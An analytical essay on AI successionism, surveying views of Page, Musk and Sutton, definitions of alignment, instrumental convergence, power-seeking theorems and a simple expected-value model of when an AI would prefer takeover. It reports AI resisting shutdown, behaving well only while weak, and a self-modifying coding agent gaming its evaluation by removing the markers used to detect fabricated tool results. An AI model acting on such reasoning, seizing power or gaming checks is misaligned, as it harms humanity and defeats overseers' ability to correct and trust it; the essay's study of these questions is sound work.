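# The goals AI successionists want successor AI to have, and which of them would make it hostile to humans

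## What AI successionists mean by succession and by alignment

AI successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes its adherents as regarding AI as humanity's "rightful heir", and reports that staff of leading AI companies are among those who gather to discuss it. Many successionists object to aligning AI with human values, so commentators often describe their aim as "unaligned" AI. That label covers people who want quite different machines, and the differences affect whether humans would keep their lives, their property and any say in their own affairs once such machines existed.

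### The remarks of Larry Page and Elon Musk

Two public remarks, eleven years apart, usually pass for endorsements of the same thing. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, made one of them to Elon Musk at Musk's birthday party in California in July 2015. As Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, told the story for The New York Times, Page predicted that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources, with the best winning. Musk replied that the machines would destroy humanity. Page then called him a "specieist", meaning a person who favors humans over the digital life-forms of the future. (The usual spelling is "speciesist". The word comes from animal ethics, where it names a prejudice in favor of one's own species.)

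Other accounts make Page's view sound more like an agenda. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a Wall Street Journal essay that draws on the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In that account, Page argues that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that restraining digital minds would be wrong. The harshest version comes from Musk's testimony in April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had answered that this would be fine so long as AI survived.

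That last remark deserves some caution, because Musk had a reason to make the quarrel vivid. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that he also told the jury OpenAI existed because of Page's insult. The account by Metz and colleagues, who spoke with two of the party guests, does not include the remark. The date is also in dispute. Walter Isaacson's biography puts the argument at Musk's 2013 birthday party, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*.

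Musk made the other remark himself. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and is not needed after that. In August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, a post quoted at the start of Ginevra Davis's *The Silicon Man* (2026) in Arena Magazine. He added that this was looking more and more likely, according to the Spanish translation in Alvy (2015), *Superinteligencias futuras*. On October 5, 2026 he used the image more positively, writing that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026), *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, collected the reactions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concluded that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI took Musk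 to mean that people are building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gave a milder interpretation, treating the post as a new version of an old warning from a man who still talks about the risks of AI.

Neither Page nor Musk named the goals the successor should have. Page expected the "best" intelligence to win a competition for resources, but the best competitor may be the most ruthless one, and Page (at least as others report him) did not distinguish being capable from being good. Musk's sentence is even less specific, because a superintelligence would meet his success condition whether it carried human settlers to other stars and looked after them or killed everybody and then filled the galaxy with factories.

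Musk was more specific in his testimony. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he compared advanced AI to a very smart child. He said a parent cannot control the child once it has grown up, but can instill values such as honesty, integrity and being good. These values, which his October post gave no hint of, are at least a sketch of what a successor might care about.

### Aligned with whom?

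An AI is always aligned *with* somebody or something, and much of the confusion about "unaligned" AI comes from not saying with whom or what. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a deliberately narrow definition, in which an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Christiano and others now call this intent alignment.

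The definition concerns motives and leaves out competence. If A buys H apples in the mistaken belief that H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges, Christiano still counts A as aligned, because it was trying to do what H wants. He treats moral mistakes the same way. For him, alignment is only the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing, and working out which thing is right is a separate problem. He conceded that the definition is "extremely imprecise". Nobody knows quite what "trying" means for a machine, and "what H wants" is even harder to define. One cannot simply infer what an AI is trying to do from the objective its developers trained it on, since evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet few people try to maximize it.

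Christiano's definition also doesn't specify why the AI is trying to do what its operator wants. An employee can do what an employer wants for the wage while caring about entirely different things. An AI with its own goals could in principle serve an operator in a similar way, for as long as the arrangement suited it. So having its own goals does not by itself make an AI misaligned in Christiano's sense, though it does make the alignment seem fragile.

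H can be one person, a company or a government, and in conversation H tends to grow. Speaking to AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano described an aligned system as one that tries to do what "we" want. His example of a misaligned one was an AI that wants a great many paperclips in the long run while humanity wants human flourishing. The operator has become the whole species. With paperclips the shift does no harm, since an AI of that kind lets down its operator, humanity and any plausible morality all at once. But this has become the standard picture of unaligned AI, and it makes the three failures look like one. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, blames the picture for much of the belief that a future shaped by unaligned AI would be nearly worthless. (The evidence there is a Twitter poll, so it is better to treat this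 as a plausible guess.)

These failures can occur separately. For example, the generals of a military junta might order their AI to plan the arrest of their opponents, and the AI might refuse because it does not want those people harmed. It would be unaligned with its operator, but most people in the world would be relieved that it refused.

A calculation in *Eigenism* (2026), a paper on ethics for a society of humans and AIs, shows how an AI could follow a moral theory and still be unaligned with humanity. A human life takes many resources to sustain and is prone to suffering, and the same resources might support many contented digital minds. If only total happiness matters, a hundred trillion barely happy AIs outweigh human civilization, and utilitarianism seems to demand replacing humans with them. An AI that did so would act against the wishes of nearly everyone alive. *Eigenism* avoids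 this conclusion by denying that anyone should judge populations from an impartial "view from nowhere", but a convinced utilitarian could reply that the AI was right.

Conversely, an AI can be aligned with humanity but not with morality. Suppose almost everybody wants cheap meat from factory farms, or wants digital minds to do unpleasant work without rest, and an AI gives people what they want. If animals or digital minds are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count morally for their own sake, then the AI is doing something terrible.

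Successionists need to know how often humanity and morality would diverge, which is a philosophical question. Forethought, a research organization, discusses in its newsletter the worry that AIs which pursue the good might produce a world alien to human values. One of its replies is that on many philosophical views, what is objectively valuable is what people would want after ideal reflection. If so, an AI that serves morality also serves humans indirectly. This reassurance fails if value has nothing to do with what humans would want on reflection. A more practical difficulty is that eight billion people want different things, so "aligned with humanity" means little without a rule for combining their wishes. Christiano's definition contains no such rule, and he did not intend it to.

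### Control succession and experiential succession

"Succession" also has more than one meaning, depending on what passes from humans to AI. In a control succession, AI rather than humans steers the future, though humans may live on. The mild versions are hardly successionist. For example, if AI systems turned out to be much harder to corrupt than officials are, a country might reasonably hand them parts of its administration while its citizens kept the final word. In the strong version, AI systems acting of their own volition should decide where the world goes, and humans should not choose or judge its direction, perhaps not even in their own lives. People might also deliberately give control to an AI they had come to trust, a plan usually called handover.

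The other answer is experiential succession, in which AI replaces humans as the beings whose lives give the world its value. Most people think the universe has value because it contains beings who can enjoy things and suffer. Supporters of experiential succession think a universe without humans or other organic life could still be good, and possibly better than any human future, provided the AIs in it had experiences worth having.

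Many people who firmly oppose human extinction could accept that a conscious AI's experiences would matter. Experiential successionists go further and claim that those experiences could make up for the loss of everyone else. Their position depends on the AIs being conscious. If the AIs feel nothing, experiential succession will have failed by its own standard, and no one will be left to recognize the failure.

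Either kind of succession can happen without the other. An AI government could keep humans comfortable for a million years, with humans still among the beings whose lives matter. Or a human government could fill space with happy digital minds that must follow human-written laws, and let its own population dwindle through low birth rates. In the first case, the AI's goals determine nearly everything, including whether humans stay comfortable. In the second, the AI's goals matter less, and whether digital minds can feel matters a great deal.

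Neither definition includes killing people. The 2026 paper *Reframing AI Loss of Control* notes that some successionists explicitly oppose tormenting or destroying humans but still accept that future digital species may replace humanity as we know it. Page's view, as Musk describes it, fits the bluntest form of experiential succession, because it treats the survival of AI as making up for the death of all humans. His view as Metz and colleagues describe it is harder to classify, because he also expected humans and machines to merge.

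### Displacement and transformation

Merging raises the question of who the successors are. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (October 2026), the philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of Silicon Valley's ideas about the future, compares the successionists' AI to an invasive species released on an island, because people would build autonomous superintelligences from scratch and then be displaced by them. Other technologists want humans to become posthuman by enhancing their bodies and brains or uploading their minds to computers. Torres cites Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has argued that people must merge with machines to survive superintelligence, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has written that digital human minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits. These changes would continue the human line in a different form, whereas displacement would end it and leave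 something unrelated in its place.

Torres distinguishes wanting posthumans to exist alongside ordinary humans (the coexistence view) from wanting them to replace ordinary humans, but thinks the difference matters less than its defenders suppose. Torres finds coexistence wholly implausible, because posthumans would run everything and have no use for ordinary humans, who would go on consuming resources that posthumans could use for something else. Torres therefore counts many would-be posthumans as "pro-extinctionist", while granting that Amodei would probably never say in public that the human species should die out.

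The argument works only if posthumans would care about humans solely as a means to something, which may be true. But people spend money and effort on elderly parents and nature reserves without expecting a return, though they have also driven many species extinct. The outcome in such cases depends on what the powerful party cares about, not on whether the weaker one is useful. Torres' distinction therefore tells us where the successors come from but not how they would treat the remaining humans. An uploaded billionaire could be more dangerous to ordinary people than an AI that has no human ancestry but values them.

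Successionists do not distinguish between the two. At a symposium in New York in September 2025, Samuel met a biologist who wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans and conceded that only some people would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company, sitting next to her, did not mind if no humans survived.

### Three aims under one name

If we can't tell what successors would want from the kind of succession or from their ancestry, we have to look at the goals successionists want them to have. These goals can be reduced to three.

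Self-directed AI is AI that its makers want to pursue its own goals rather than goals people set for it. Its best-known defender is the computer scientist Richard Sutton, whom Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* calls a "distinguished advocate" of letting artificial life loose even if it surpasses humanity.

Morally aligned AI is AI designed to do what is impartially good or right, without giving humans special weight. It might protect humans or replace them, depending on which morality is correct and whether the AI has found it.

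Unconstrained AI is AI that its makers want to run without imposed limits on its conduct, values or growth. Effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to develop AI as fast as possible, comes closest to this aim. Its followers don't have to decide what the AI should care about.

Giving an AI its own goals, aligning it morally and leaving it unconstrained are separate choices. A developer could give an AI goals of its own and still keep it behind strict limits. If developers train an AI to hold moral goals, it has not chosen those goals itself, and someone who cares about machine autonomy might object to that. An unconstrained AI could also be intent-aligned with its owner, in which case the risk to everyone else would come from the owner's aims.

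People who write about successionism nonetheless treat these aims as one, and often they are accurately reporting what they hear. By Samuel's definition, successionists believe that AIs could become our moral superiors, that it is therefore wrong to keep them down, and that it is wrong even to align them with human values. The first belief belongs with morally aligned AI and the second with unconstrained AI. An essay on SSC Podcast (2024) likewise treats Page's charge against Musk and effective accelerationism as the same question from different angles. Combining the aims may be good enough for a reader who wants to know whether humans should have successors, but it doesn't help one who wants to know how the successors would behave.

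In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2025) offers an explanation for the bundling. He asks why successionist ideas spread, setting aside whether they are true. People who build advanced AI have usually heard the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they want to think of themselves as good. Powerful AI also threatens to make human achievement obsolete, which is sad, and resisting it may put people on the losing side of history. Kulveit expects ideas to spread when they relieve these tensions by letting believers feel that they are heroes, that they are on the winning side of history, and that the future will be good.

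Kulveit groups the existing ideas that successionist views can draw on by their function. Some lower the value of humans ("we are just apes"). Others raise the standing of AI, by extending the moral circle to digital minds or by describing AIs as humanity's children. Still others present succession as inevitable or celebrate the strong replacing the weak. He quotes Sutton on AI as children who grow into their own beings, the writer Daniel Faggella on minds as far above humans as humans are above rodents, and an accelerationist text on the thermodynamics of life. These have little in common as proposals for what an AI should want, but they are interchangeable as comfort, and a person who needs comfort can take some of each. Kulveit says such ideas tend to leave out the hard questions, such as what would make the AIs morally valuable and who has the right to decide.

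Kulveit's account is plausible, but he supports it with quotations and a mechanism rather than measurements. One commenter objected that it is bad form to analyze opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that much the same essay could be written about the AI safety movement. The complaint is fair, and Kulveit partly accepted it, agreeing that several different examples would have been better. His account may explain why the three aims occur together, but an idea that comforts people can still be true, so each aim still needs to be judged on its own arguments.

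Kulveit also noticed that successionists often defend the modest claim that *some* form of succession might be desirable one day, then argue as if they had shown that the forms likely to happen by default are good. This makes their aims harder to judge. A developer may try to build a morally wise machine and end up with one that cares about something like paperclips, and a good argument for the wise machine doesn't make the other one safer. Judging each aim therefore means asking what happens to humans if its supporters get the AI they want, and what happens if they build a different one by mistake.

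## What would make a successor AI hostile to humans

An AI is hostile to humans if it is disposed to kill, dispossess or disempower people against their will. This disposition can stay hidden for a long time, because a hostile AI may do useful work while it is too weak to gain by doing anything else. An AI that isn't hostile may still kill somebody by mistake. Hostility in this sense doesn't require hatred or any other feeling.

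### Malice, indifference and principle

A malicious AI has harm to humans as a final goal, something it wants for its own sake. Hardly anyone sets out to build one, but an AI could also become malicious for practical reasons. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro described how in a 2008 lecture, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). An agent in a conflict may gain by rewriting its own goals so that it values retaliating against anyone who harms it, even when doing so leaves it worse off. If it lets its opponents see the change, they are deterred because they know the threat is sincere. An AI that did this to protect itself from humans would really want to hurt some of them.

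An indifferent AI harms people because they are in its way, as a builder might drain a pond without thinking about the frogs, while a principled AI harms them because it judges that doing so is right. The utilitarian AI that replaces humanity in *Eigenism* might do so while regretting every human death. Some humans already reason this way on behalf of other species. Torres mentions the Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe environmentalist group that calls for killing all humans to save the biosphere.

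People might be able to avoid the danger from an indifferent AI by keeping out of its way or offering it a better deal. A malicious AI would seek people out to harm them, and a principled one might reject any deal as a bribe.

### Decline, displacement and lost power

The definition follows ordinary ideas about rights. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines that aliens far more advanced than humans are coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. He bets that even Larry Page would side with the humans, and he thinks this would be no more bigoted than a Native American not wanting English colonists to wipe out Native Americans. He thinks the rights to life, liberty and property matter more than which civilization is superior, and he would be most willing to accept AI successors that did not want to replace humans by force.

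It can be hard to tell whether something happens against people's will. In one of Torres's hypothetical cases, a superintelligent AI persuades everyone that having children is wrong, and humanity dies out over the next 120 years. If the AI gave honest arguments that people were free to reject, it was not hostile, even though it ended the species, because it killed nobody and took nothing. If it lied or exploited weaknesses in human psychology, it took a very important decision away from people. AI companions that people come to prefer to human partners raise the same problem. One test is whether people would still have gone along if they had known what the AI was doing and why.

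An AI that killed everybody instantly and painlessly in their sleep would still be hostile, because nobody agreed to it. Some philosophers follow Epicurus in thinking that death cannot harm the person who dies, but even they might think the AI should ask for consent first. If an AI wanted the Earth's surface for solar panels and moved everyone to comfortable space stations against their wishes, it would also be hostile, because it would have taken their home from them.

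An AI that seized every government would also be hostile, even if people lived longer and grew richer under it. A voluntary handover is different, but some people would still oppose it. If 60 percent of voters give an AI final authority, the other 40 percent lose power against their will, and later generations who want it back might be unable to get it. The losers of an ordinary election can try again in a few years, but an irrevocable handover removes that chance. Majority support therefore doesn't fully settle whether an AI that accepts power this way is hostile.

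### Killing people and losing the future

Philosophers who ask whether extinction by superintelligence would be bad often don't separate the killing from the loss of humanity's future. Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct, with its suffering and early deaths, from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that a violent process would be terrible, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the state of being extinct would be bad.

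On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the way it happens, so if everyone freely decided not to have children, nothing bad would have happened. On further-loss views, humanity would also have lost the happiness, art and science that the future could have contained. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who held such a view, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the worst crime imaginable. Pro-extinctionists think that a world without humans would be better than one with them, though most of them forbid killing anyone to bring that about.

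Whether a successor AI is hostile depends on how it replaces humans. Conscious AIs that composed music and did science might partly make up for the lost future, but they wouldn't make up for killing eight billion people. So a good successor civilization doesn't show that the AI wasn't hostile. On further-loss views, a peaceful and voluntary human decline could be a tragedy even if no AI was hostile.

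Torres points out that some philosophers define "humanity" as any intelligent life that originated on Earth. Under that definition, a superintelligence could kill every member of *Homo sapiens* without causing human extinction, because the superintelligence would itself count as humanity.

### Intelligence and goals

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A mind could have an enormous amount of that skill and want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. So Bostrom warned against assuming, as some people do, that a superior intelligence would be wise and therefore kind.

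Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a brilliant one that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay brilliant for long. He also allows that there may be moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them. His point is that an AI could be superb at planning and still lack that understanding. (Nick Land, an influential accelerationist philosopher, rejects orthogonality, and some other philosophers expect advanced minds to converge on morality.)

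The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and is little help in predicting which ones people will build. An AI that cares about human welfare is just as possible as one whose goal is to count grains of sand, although Bostrom suspects the sand counter would be easier to make. If the thesis is true, intelligence does not guarantee good goals, but the thesis alone gives no reason to expect an AI to attack humans.

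### The instrumental convergence argument

Omohundro and Bostrom gave that further reason. Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot. Unless people designed it very carefully, he said, it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. It would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Bostrom called the general idea instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals would converge on similar instrumental ones. As an argument for hostility, it needs roughly these premises:

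1. The AI chooses actions for their expected effect on some final goal.
2. For almost any such goal, it helps to stay switched on, keep the goal, become smarter, and have better technology and more resources.
3. A capable AI will notice this and pursue these things.
4. Humans can switch the AI off or change its goals, and they use land, energy and matter that it could use.
5. The AI can overcome human resistance, and nothing else it cares about gives it enough reason to hold back.

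Omohundro used an argument from economics to defend the picture of AI as consistent and goal-directed. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, wasting fuel and never ending up better off. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to find and remove such weaknesses in itself until it acts as if it were maximizing a single consistent measure of value. Bostrom is more cautious, because fixing inconsistent beliefs takes effort, and an agent loses little by having some if it doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker who could exploit them.

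The claim about useful means is the most intuitive. A chess-playing robot can't play if somebody switches it off. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro's later restatement, points out that the robot would also benefit from extra computing power and from money for chess books and tutors. Bostrom argued that even a modest goal could lead an AI to want unlimited resources. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep recounting them, because each check would make it slightly more certain of success. It would stop only when it had something better to do with the resources. But he also noted that an agent without easy ways to gather resources may decide they aren't worth the effort, and that an agent arriving late may find that its rivals already own everything.

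Omohundro and Bostrom reasoned that an AI that wants paperclips will guard that goal, because it will expect fewer paperclips if it stops wanting them (with exceptions, such as goals that take up too much storage). Southan, Ward and Semler dispute this in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025). They argue that an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has, because it no longer has the old one. This may show that dropping a goal is not irrational, but it doesn't show that an AI that can foresee the loss of paperclips will let engineers change its goal.

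### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to replace these intuitions with proofs. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, used a standard model of decision-making, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and a reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. They defined the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

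POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V(s) is the total reward an optimal agent collects starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the formula averages over many possible reward functions. Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. A dead end, where the agent must stay forever, then has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. A state where the agent can stay put or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

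The proof starts with any reward function and covers every way of reassigning its numbers to different states. If going right gives an agent a copy of all the options it would have on the left, plus some more, then going right is optimal for at least as many of the resulting reward functions as going left. Turner and colleagues used the same reasoning to show that an agent maximizing its long-run average reward will tend to avoid shutdown, because a machine that is off can't reach any other state.

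*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a small example. The video game character Pac-Man can die to a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Dying is best in two of them, and staying alive to eat a fruit is best in the other four. Survival is favored more often because two of the three outcomes involve staying alive, not because life is valued for itself.

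Turner and Tadepalli also showed that the agent need not be optimal, as long as people could redirect it by changing its settings. If they can turn each setting that leads to death into n different settings that lead to survival, with no overlap between these groups, then settings that lead to survival outnumber those that lead to death by at least n to one. The theorem doesn't cover a Pac-Man that walks into the ghost whatever its settings.

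These results depend on strong assumptions. The original theorems cover optimal agents in finite, fully observable worlds. Both papers count every shuffled version equally, whereas designers choose rewards for a purpose and usually try to choose good ones. A trained system may also not pursue its reward at all. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that rewards strengthen habits during training, such as the trash-collecting routines of a robot rewarded for picking up trash, without making the system seek the reward itself. Most importantly, the theorems don't cover harm to others. Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted agents would gather resources at others' expense, but had no formal account of when seeking power disempowers other agents.

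### From useful to worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that Bostrom is too quick to infer that something is rational to pursue because it would be valuable to have. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with his own projects, but he isn't trying to become one, because he values his time more than the money and might fail anyway. What an AI pursues likewise depends on what it would have to give up, how likely it is to succeed and what would happen if it failed.

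Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia with random desires to see what follows from rationality alone. The value Sia gives to each way the world could go is chosen independently of the others, with the same average and a symmetrical spread. In a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. So if her only options were to seize a power station or leave it alone, nobody could predict which she would choose.

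When Sia has more options or faces a series of choices, Gallow does find that she is biased toward acts that leave less to chance, toward keeping her desires, and toward acts that give her more choices later. Suppose she will later choose between A and B, and changing her desires now would make her choose A. If she keeps her desires, she can take whichever she likes better. The better of two random values beats a third two times out of three, if all three come from the same distribution. The same arithmetic applies to Pac-Man's two fruits and one ghost, so Gallow and Turner's group agree about more than one might expect.

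They draw different lessons from it. Gallow points out that having more choices is not the same as having power, or even staying alive. Suppose Sia can take a safe exit, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so a Sia with randomly chosen goals will usually play. A bias toward an outcome also doesn't make it likely. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

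Gallow's assumption of randomness is extreme, though, because it gives Sia no reason to prefer a world with ten chess victories to one with nine. Most goals that people give machines treat more of something as better, and extra resources systematically help with such goals. His result therefore counts against inferring danger from ignorance of an AI's goals, but particular goals could still be dangerous. Gallow ends by calling for empirical work on what future AI systems are likely to want.

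Even an AI that pursues power may not pursue it to the point of catastrophe. The philosopher David Thorstad writes in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that he has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to states, which can seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they care a little about people elsewhere. This comparison is only partly reassuring, since states have often conquered weak neighbors. The argument therefore depends heavily on its fifth premise and on what else the AI values.

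### A simple model of takeover

A small calculation brings these considerations together. Let p be the chance that a takeover succeeds, and let T, F and C be the values the AI puts on a successful takeover, a failed one and coexistence with humans. It prefers takeover when

p·T + (1 − p)·F > C

If T is greater than F, this means that p must exceed (C − F)/(T − F). The numbers below are purely illustrative.

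| Case | T | F | C | Takeover is better when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent AI | 100 | 0 | 40 | p > 0.4 |
| Goal nearly satisfied in coexistence | 100 | 0 | 95 | p > 0.95 |
| Harm to humans counts as a loss of 60 | 40 | 0 | 40 | never |
| Harm to humans counts as a gain of 60 | 160 | 0 | 40 | p > 0.25 |
| Moral gain of 1,000, harm counts as a loss of 60 | 940 | 0 | 40 | p > about 0.04 |
| Failure costs nothing | 100 | 40 | 40 | p > 0 |

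An AI with an easily satisfied goal has little to gain from a fight, but this protects humans only while the AI has a significant chance of losing. At p = 0.96 it attacks to gain the last five points, much as Bostrom's paperclip AI keeps rechecking its 32 paperclips. Concern for humans is a more reliable protection because it can make takeover unattractive even when success is certain, but it has to be large compared with what the AI stands to gain. For example, the principled AI in the table cares about humans exactly as much as the one that never attacks, yet it attacks when its chance of success is only one in twenty.

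Even a little concern for humans might lead an AI to spare their lives, though it may still take control from them. For example, if sparing humans after a takeover means a loss of 1 point for the AI, and it counts their deaths as a loss of 5, it will spare them.

The model also shows that a weak AI's good behavior is poor evidence of its goals. The indifferent AI cooperates when p is 0.3 and attacks when p is 0.5, though its goals are the same. Bostrom warned that such an AI's conduct could "instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected to do better without humans.

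The model is simplified. Real systems may not weigh outcomes this way, and the table does not cover an AI that refuses to kill whatever the gain. But the model is still a source of three questions to ask about self-directed, morally aligned and unconstrained AI: whether the AI can satisfy its goal with limited resources, how much weight it gives to the humans who already exist, and how likely a takeover is to succeed. The chance of a successful takeover depends less on the AI's goals than on its abilities, its rivals and the limits people have placed on it.

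## AI that pursues goals of its own

People who want AI to have "its own" goals can mean at least three different things.

Successionists who want AI to have goals of its own may mean goals that nobody chose. Evolution gave humans a craving for sugar without anyone deciding they should have it, and training could likewise give an AI a goal its developers never intended. Such a goal is the AI's own only in a weak sense. If a man starts craving gravel after a head injury, nobody chose that desire for him, but few people would say the injury made him freer. An unchosen goal could also be almost anything, so there is little reason to expect it to be good for the AI or anyone else.

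They may instead mean goals that the AI learns from experience. Parents can choose violin lessons for a child, but they can't choose whether the child comes to love music through years of playing. Developers would still influence the AI's goals through the rewards and surroundings they gave it, but they would not specify those goals in advance.

Or they may mean goals that the AI keeps inventing. A mathematician who proves a theorem usually soon has a new question, often one that nobody could have asked before. An AI like this needs some standard for deciding which of its new goals are worth pursuing, so the source of that standard matters a great deal.

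### Open-endedness

The study of machines that keep inventing things is called open-endedness research. Its best-known definition comes from Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They imagine an observer who watches a system produce a series of things, such as game strategies or scientific theories, and who tries to predict the later ones from the earlier ones. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting what the system will produce at time T, after seeing everything up to time t. The system is open-ended for that observer if its products are both novel and learnable:

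- Novel: for any T after t there is a still later time T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T). Someone who stops watching now will find the system's products harder and harder to predict.
- Learnable: if t < t′ < T, then L(t′, T) < L(t, T). Someone who keeps watching gets better at predicting them.

A ticking clock fails the first test, and static on a television screen fails the second, because watching static for an hour doesn't help anyone predict the next flicker. Human science seems to pass both tests, at least for human observers.

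The definition requires a system's products to be surprising and comprehensible, but not good, so a series of ever more ingenious bioweapons could also meet it. It applies to anything a system produces, so it concerns goals only when the system produces new tasks for itself.

An open-ended AI system can still depend on its makers to choose its goal. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code, keeps an archive of its past versions and builds new versions from any of them. Over many rounds it invented improvements that raised its success rate from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, the test its makers had chosen, which involves fixing real software bugs. In one experiment they scored it on whether it had stopped making up the results of tools it hadn't run, and one version got a perfect score by removing the markers they used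 to detect made-up results.

### Sutton's case for AI citizens

Richard Sutton wants AI to invent its own goals as well as its methods. He won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for helping to found reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

In a 2023 talk in Toronto, Sutton asked whether people should always treat AI as a tool or a servant. *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Rifat's summary for the host institute, reports that he thought it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and asked who would have the authority to define them. He suggested that some AIs might be more like citizens. People with different goals mostly manage to live together without being perfectly aligned, and he expected that AIs could do the same. He made an exception for systems like self-driving cars,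 but he thought it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves, and he warned that the AIs people suppressed might eventually claim their place as humanity's "successors".

The case for letting AIs choose their own goals combines a moral claim, that they deserve this freedom, with a prediction, that they would use it without endangering humans. The moral claim depends on whether AIs are moral patients, but even AIs that deserve freedom could be dangerous. The prediction depends on how similar AIs would be to human citizens. Citizens choose their own careers and religions, but nearly all of them start with some dislike of hurting people, and their parents and teachers spend years trying to strengthen it. An AI with goals of its own might have neither that initial dislike nor that upbringing.

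Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, got Sutton to set out why he thinks succession is inevitable. His argument has four steps:

1. No government or organization speaks for all of humanity, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
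4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that power will pass to AI or to AI-augmented humans. Patel accepted all four steps, but the first and last are weaker than they look. Countries have phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer and stopped most nuclear tests without a common government, though AI is far more profitable than either. And the most intelligent people don't usually run countries, so intelligence doesn't always bring power. Sutton could reply that the gap between humans and superintelligence would be more like the gap between chimpanzees and humans, and humans clearly have power over chimpanzees.

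Even if the argument is sound, it is not a reason to favor self-directed AI in particular. Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly. If some form of succession is inevitable, what the successors want matters even more.

Sutton also conceded more about teaching values to AI than his reputation would suggest. Patel compared AIs to children, saying that parents would be wrong to plan a son's presidency for him but can still teach him to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether there were any values everyone could agree on. Patel doubted it, but thought parents could teach their children well without settling the question. Sutton then accepted that people try to teach general principles that make good developments more likely. He added that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, which he called "a very important point". He still expected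 the children to have values that seem strange to their grandparents.

So Sutton doesn't seem to object to all influence over an AI's goals. If developers may teach an AI to be honest, they may align it with at least one value. An AI that changed people's lives only with their consent would not be hostile to humans, whatever else it wanted. But it would have to care about that consent, or have some other strong reason to respect it.

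The following month, The Wall Street Journal printed remarks by Sutton that sound much less protective. According to the excerpts on Slashdot, he again compared AIs to children, and asked whether any parent would want a button to switch off a child who did the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered that there is nothing "sacred about human DNA" and that most species go extinct eventually. If humans were keeping the universe from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK".

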